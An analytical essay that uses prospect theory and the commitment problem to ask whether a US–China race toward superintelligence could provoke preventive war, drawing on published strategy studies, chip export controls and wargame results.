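Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They write that superintelligence would speed up all later military research. It might reveal where an enemy hides its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce a missile defence that could stop retaliation. A state that was the only one to have it could then impose its will on all the others. Its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to go as planned.

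Fear of this outcome could tempt rivals to attack before it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues give two nuclear precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) expects states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI, through actions ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a system to physical strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none may dare to make such a bid. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate,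 build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

Writers on AI often call such attacks pre-emptive. In Levy's terms they would usually be preventive, because the state that is ahead need not be about to attack anyone.

### Why war may still be unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways the race could lead to preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

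RAND, an American research organization, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers on the same question. The contributors disagree about how dangerous the race is. Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how a shift in power can cause war, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not produce that kind of shift. A nuclear power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, so even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

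Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, a government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be able to launch one. Miles Brundage likewise warns that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first".

Practical obstacles may still stop a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one side total dominance. In Powell's model,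 such a slow shift is much less likely to cause war than a sudden one.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency could lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it may also reduce the risk of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they argue, leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to avoid accepting the rival's decisive advantage.

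*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign that was already under way. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are not evidence that a state will start a war because it expects to fall behind in AI.

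### What a loss frame would add

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rival that is running out of time to act, and Rendall and colleagues rely on the history of states that feared a decisive shift in power. Either argument for preventive attack could persuade leaders who weigh gains and losses equally, so the case does not depend on a loss frame.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make the connection with the commitment problem explicit. They consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. One obstacle is the power shift problem. A penalty large enough to deter the United States from breaking its word today might be too small to matter once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the intentions behind the promise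 change because new officials take over or power changes the old ones. They cite Powell's model as the classic example of how such a shift can lead to war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result using game theory. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would grow the most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. If every result were certain, adding a loss frame to this model would change nothing, because leaders would still rank the results in the same order. Under prospect theory, a higher position is always worth more than a lower one, wherever the reference point lies. Root's later models add pre-emptive strikes, and a loss frame could matter there if the outcome of a strike were uncertain.

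One passage by Hendrycks and colleagues comes close to describing a loss frame. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The gamble they describe is reckless development, not an attack. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, makes the same point. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

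Accepting a ten per cent risk would not show that leaders were in a loss frame. Suppose a state at 200 on an index of relative power can wait and fall to 150, or race and either stay at 200 or fall to 0 in a disaster. Leaders who care only about the average outcome would accept up to a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If we count both consumption utility and gain-loss utility, using the 1992 value function, leaders who expected to stay at 200 would accept about 27 per cent, and leaders who already expected to fall to 150 would accept about 20 per cent. All three would take a ten per cent risk. These figures are too high for a disaster that could kill everyone, because an index of relative power cannot represent an outcome that ruins both sides.

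Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopolies also has more than one explanation. A state that alone has AGI has something to lose, and Levy's evidence suggests that people quickly come to treat a gain as their own. The state might therefore be willing to take risks to keep a monopoly it had held for only a few months. But it would also have the best chance of winning, whereas a follower would have to attack a rival that was already ahead. Levy holds that the preventive motive is strongest when victory looks likely, which would explain the difference between the two states without appealing to psychology.

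Leaders' expectations could help separate the two explanations. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Leaders who had expected to lose their monopoly within a year should feel less loss when it ended than leaders who had expected to keep it. If those who expected to lose it fought just as readily, their military advantage would probably be the better explanation.

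### Three governments with bad news

The state at 200 fought when its decline was a surprise and waited when its leaders had long expected the decline. We can apply the same calculation to three governments in an AI race, using an index of each state's overall position relative to its rival. The first is ahead and expected to stay ahead, but has learned that its rival will overtake it. The second has been falling behind for years and expects to fall further. The third is behind and expected to catch up, but has just learned that it won't.

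Each government can either wait and end up at its newly forecast position, or attack its rival's AI programme. An attack is equally likely to leave it 50 points above that position or 55 points below.

| Government | Position today | Position it had expected | Forecast if it waits | Choice if it measures from today | Choice if it measures from what it expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that expected to stay ahead | 200 | 200 | 150 | Attack, by 0.3 | Attack, by 0.3 |
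| Follower used to falling behind | 150 | 100 | 100 | Attack, by 0.3 | Wait, by 25.1 |
| Follower that expected to catch up | 150 | 200 | 150 | Wait, by 25.1 | Attack, by 0.3 |

We cannot tell from the leader's choice which reference point it uses, because its current position is the same as the one it expected. We can tell from the choices of the two followers. If governments measure from the present, the follower that is used to decline is the dangerous one, because it is about to lose something it has. If they measure from expectations, the disappointed follower is the dangerous one, even though it is not about to lose anything.

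The disappointed follower is also an unusually good case for separating the effect of disappointed expectations from the commitment problem. Its strength relative to its rival stays the same, so the rival gains no new power to make demands. In the bargaining model, it therefore has no more reason to fight than before. If such a government still became more willing to attack, its disappointed expectations would be a plausible cause.

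These are inferences from a model, and real cases would rarely be this simple. A follower that learns it will not catch up in AI may also learn that the leader is about to pull further ahead, which would restore the commitment problem. The preference for attack is also very small, as before, and assumes an even chance of success. If the disappointed follower had only a 40 per cent chance, as states that are behind may well have, it would prefer waiting by about 24 points.

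A disappointed state that is behind in AI could also respond without attacking, by spending more on research, stealing the leader's work or taking fewer precautions. Reference points seem to matter less as the stakes grow, so expectations may influence whether a government tries a deniable cyberattack more than whether it risks nuclear war.

### What American and Chinese officials expect

According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on China suggest that experts there do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They see the competition as gradual and believe that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the most capable model. They also believe that open models, which anyone can download, may win China long-term influence abroad even if they are less powerful.

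Rendall and colleagues give similar evidence about public statements. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the idea of an AI race, as saying that people linked to the United States created and spread almost all of the story that China is in one. They think the United States' repeated loosening of chip export controls also suggests that it has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

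This evidence is weak. Mazarr summarizes other people's reports, and what Chinese experts think may differ from what the leadership thinks. A president who says his country will stay ahead may be trying to reassure voters or investors. A private forecast that assumed a continuing lead would be better evidence, for the same reason that Levy's historians should prefer plans and private papers to speeches.

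If the description is right, neither government is now in a loss frame about AI, because neither expects to lose much. That is reassuring for now, but the two countries would react differently to bad news. American leaders resemble the government in the first row of the table. Their confidence gives them no reason to attack, but it also means they would be surprised if they were overtaken. In the expectations-based model, leaders who allowed even a small chance of decline were much less inclined to fight, which implies that a more modest forecast would be safer.

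Chinese leaders may be using a different measure, such as how many factories use AI. If so, they may feel no loss when an American company releases a better model, because a country that trails on the American index could be level or even ahead on theirs. Researchers who want to know whether a government feels that it is losing would therefore need to find out what it measures before asking what level it expected.

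American companies can also change Chinese expectations without government involvement. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A commercial product launch could therefore look to them like a change in the balance of power between states.

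### How far behind is a follower?

Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

Public tests also leave out any system that a company or government keeps to itself, and a decisive lead would probably appear first in such a system. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a stronger system may expect to fall behind even if the two countries are equal on all their published scores.

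The gap in ability between two countries can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. Suppose two countries improve at the same pace, with one three months behind. When the leader reaches a certain level, its AI begins to help with research and its pace doubles. The follower reaches that level three months later, and by then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in six months. The follower is still three months behind, but the difference in ability is twice as large. Patell and Guest mention this as one way a small early lead could become a large one.

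So a government could reasonably look at a three-month gap and forecast either near-equality or defeat, depending heavily on whether it believes progress will accelerate, which experts disagree about. In the expectations-based model, no single outcome would shock leaders this unsure very much, so their sense of loss may be weaker. But their uncertainty could also make a mistaken attack more likely. Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's strength and intentions.

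### Chip export controls

Training and running the most capable AI takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States restricts which of them China can buy. Chinese companies have already lost access to chips they could once buy. They also expect to train weaker systems than they otherwise could, but nobody yet knows how much weaker.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that as the United States uses harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and China retaliates, a "cornered China" may look for leverage in other disputes, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues also consider Taiwan a danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

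Japan in 1941 is the obvious comparison. American restrictions had already cut off most of its oil, and its leaders could forecast when their stocks would run low. Chips differ from oil because a computer keeps working after its supplier stops selling new ones. A country under chip controls falls behind gradually, which gives its leaders more time to adjust and less reason to act by a particular date.

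The controls have also changed repeatedly. For example, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese leaders could see such a change as a gain or a loss, depending on their reference point. Suppose China could once buy 100 units of advanced chips a year, controls cut this to 60, and a later decision raises it to 80. Leaders who compare the 80 with the recent 60 see a gain of 20, while those who compare it with the original 100, or who had expected the United States to lift the controls altogether, see a loss of 20.

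If the United States then reverses the decision and supply returns to 60, China has as many chips as it had before the change. But if its leaders had adjusted to 80, they first felt a gain worth about 14 and then a loss worth about −31. Loosening controls and then tightening them again leaves the leaders feeling worse off than if nothing had changed. This supports making concessions only when they are likely to last, unless China expects the reversal from the start.

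Frequent changes to the controls could also keep the loss from seeming final. In Imas's experiments, paper losses led people to take more risks. By analogy, Chinese leaders who think pressure might end the controls may take more risks than leaders who have accepted them as permanent. The analogy is loose because participants in the experiments could win back their money by gambling, while a blockade of Taiwan would not obviously restore China's access to chips. It might improve China's position only relative to the United States, by cutting off American access as well.

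The United States has its own reference point. Officials who measure from the present American lead could see the sale of better chips to China as a loss, even though it earns money for an American company. Each government could then see the same rule as the other's attempt to take something from it.

### What players do in exercises

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how governments might respond to falling behind. In Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and states such as the United States and China while the technology advances from turn to turn. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers said that this concern had grown over time.

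*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's exercises about the day after a breakthrough in AGI, in which players advised the American government. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

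Both results fit the commitment problem. A player who expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a good reason to act quickly, whatever its reference point. The RAND result is useful mainly because players in the same exercise drew different conclusions from the same events. This suggests that beliefs about how large and lasting the shift would be, the variables in Powell's model, can matter a great deal.

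It is hard to learn about losses from either exercise. Players have only a few hours to get used to a position that real officials may have held for decades, so a team that starts the game in the lead may not feel that the lead belongs to it. Players also risk nothing by starting a war, and some may find attacking more interesting.

Organizers could make such a game more informative by giving two groups of players the same position and forecast, but telling one group that its government had planned for years on catching up and the other that it had always expected to stay behind. If the first group attacked more often, the balance of power could not explain the difference. Heffetz's results suggest that the expectation must sink in, so the first group might need to play several turns in which it really was catching up.

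### Reassurance, secrecy and sudden announcements

Reassurance can work by making the future less threatening, which helps regardless of the reference point leaders use. Patell and Guest point out that a rival has reason to fear being trampled only if three things are true: overwhelming AI power is possible, the United States will get it, and the United States would want to use it. Doubt about any of these makes reassurance easier. A government that gives the first a 60 per cent chance, and each of the others a 60 per cent chance if those before it are true, will put the overall danger at about 22 per cent.

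To see whether that is enough to cause war, suppose the rival is at 200 and will stay there if the United States leaves it alone, but will fall to 0 if the United States tramples it. If the rival attacks now, it has an even chance of ending up at 200 or 95. Leaders who care only about the average outcome will attack if they put the chance of being trampled above about 26 per cent. Leaders who judge outcomes only as gains or losses from 200 will attack above about 28 per cent, slightly later, because waiting is now the bigger gamble. But people also give small probabilities too much weight. If we include that tendency, using the 1992 estimates, these leaders will attack at about 20 per cent.

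In this example, fear of an unlikely catastrophe encourages war more than the loss frame does. That fear also means that modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. If the United States persuaded its rival that the chance of America wanting to use its power was 50 per cent instead of 60, the overall danger would fall from 22 to 18 per cent, and none of these leaders would attack.

Persuasion of this kind faces the type shift problem, because a promise made by today's officials may not bind tomorrow's. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each have defences that would let it withstand an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger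 and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare to counter a rival's new weapons. A state can build resilience without trusting anyone. In the original example, if resilience raised the result of waiting from 150 to 160, leaders would wait whether their reference point was 200 or 150.

Promises are riskier if expectations set the reference point. Suppose a follower at 150 expects to stay there until the leader promises to share enough technology to bring it to 170. If the leader breaks the promise, the follower is still at 150, with the same chances in a war, but it has lost 20 relative to the 170 it had come to expect. Its preference for waiting over an attack that could leave it at 200 or 95 falls from about 25 points to 11. A leader that judged the follower's mood only by what the follower had would miss this change.

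A state can hide where it keeps its AI or how much progress it has made. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the system, and Mueller includes concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Hiding the location protects against attack under any reference point, but the effects of hiding progress depend on the reference point. If rivals measure losses from their present position, secrecy delays when they see a loss coming and doesn't make the loss any greater once they find out. If they measure from what they expected, secrecy lets them keep expecting to catch up, so a follower that could have got used to being behind is disappointed when it learns the truth.

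Openness has the opposite effects. Regular, believable reports of a growing lead would give a rival time to lower its expectations, and in the model of gradual news, each report then gives it little reason to gamble. Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could make the world safer by giving states a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage objects that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. An expectations-based account supports Kreps on transparency but not on speed, because a rival needs time to adjust to what it learns. If a rival instead measures losses from its present position, early openness would only give it more time to foresee a loss and act to prevent it.

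Policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence has a similar effect to secrecy. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction foresees no loss and has no reason to attack. But it also still expects to keep its present place in the world. If a rival's AI suddenly began to improve itself in plain view, that government would have to abandon both its disbelief and that expectation within a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues consider such a moment especially dangerous because the threat would be evident. If expectations set the reference point, the surprise would also be greatest then.

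Leaders who measure gains and losses from the present care about a sudden announcement only for what it reveals about the future, and would judge the same facts the same way if they had learned them over several years. For leaders who measure from what they expected, the suddenness itself adds to the danger, which is a reason to tell a rival about a breakthrough well before it changes the balance of power. The commitment problem is a reason not to, since a rival that learns early has more time to attack before the balance shifts. Advance notice is therefore safest when an attack is unlikely to succeed, or when the notice comes with a guarantee that the rival can check.
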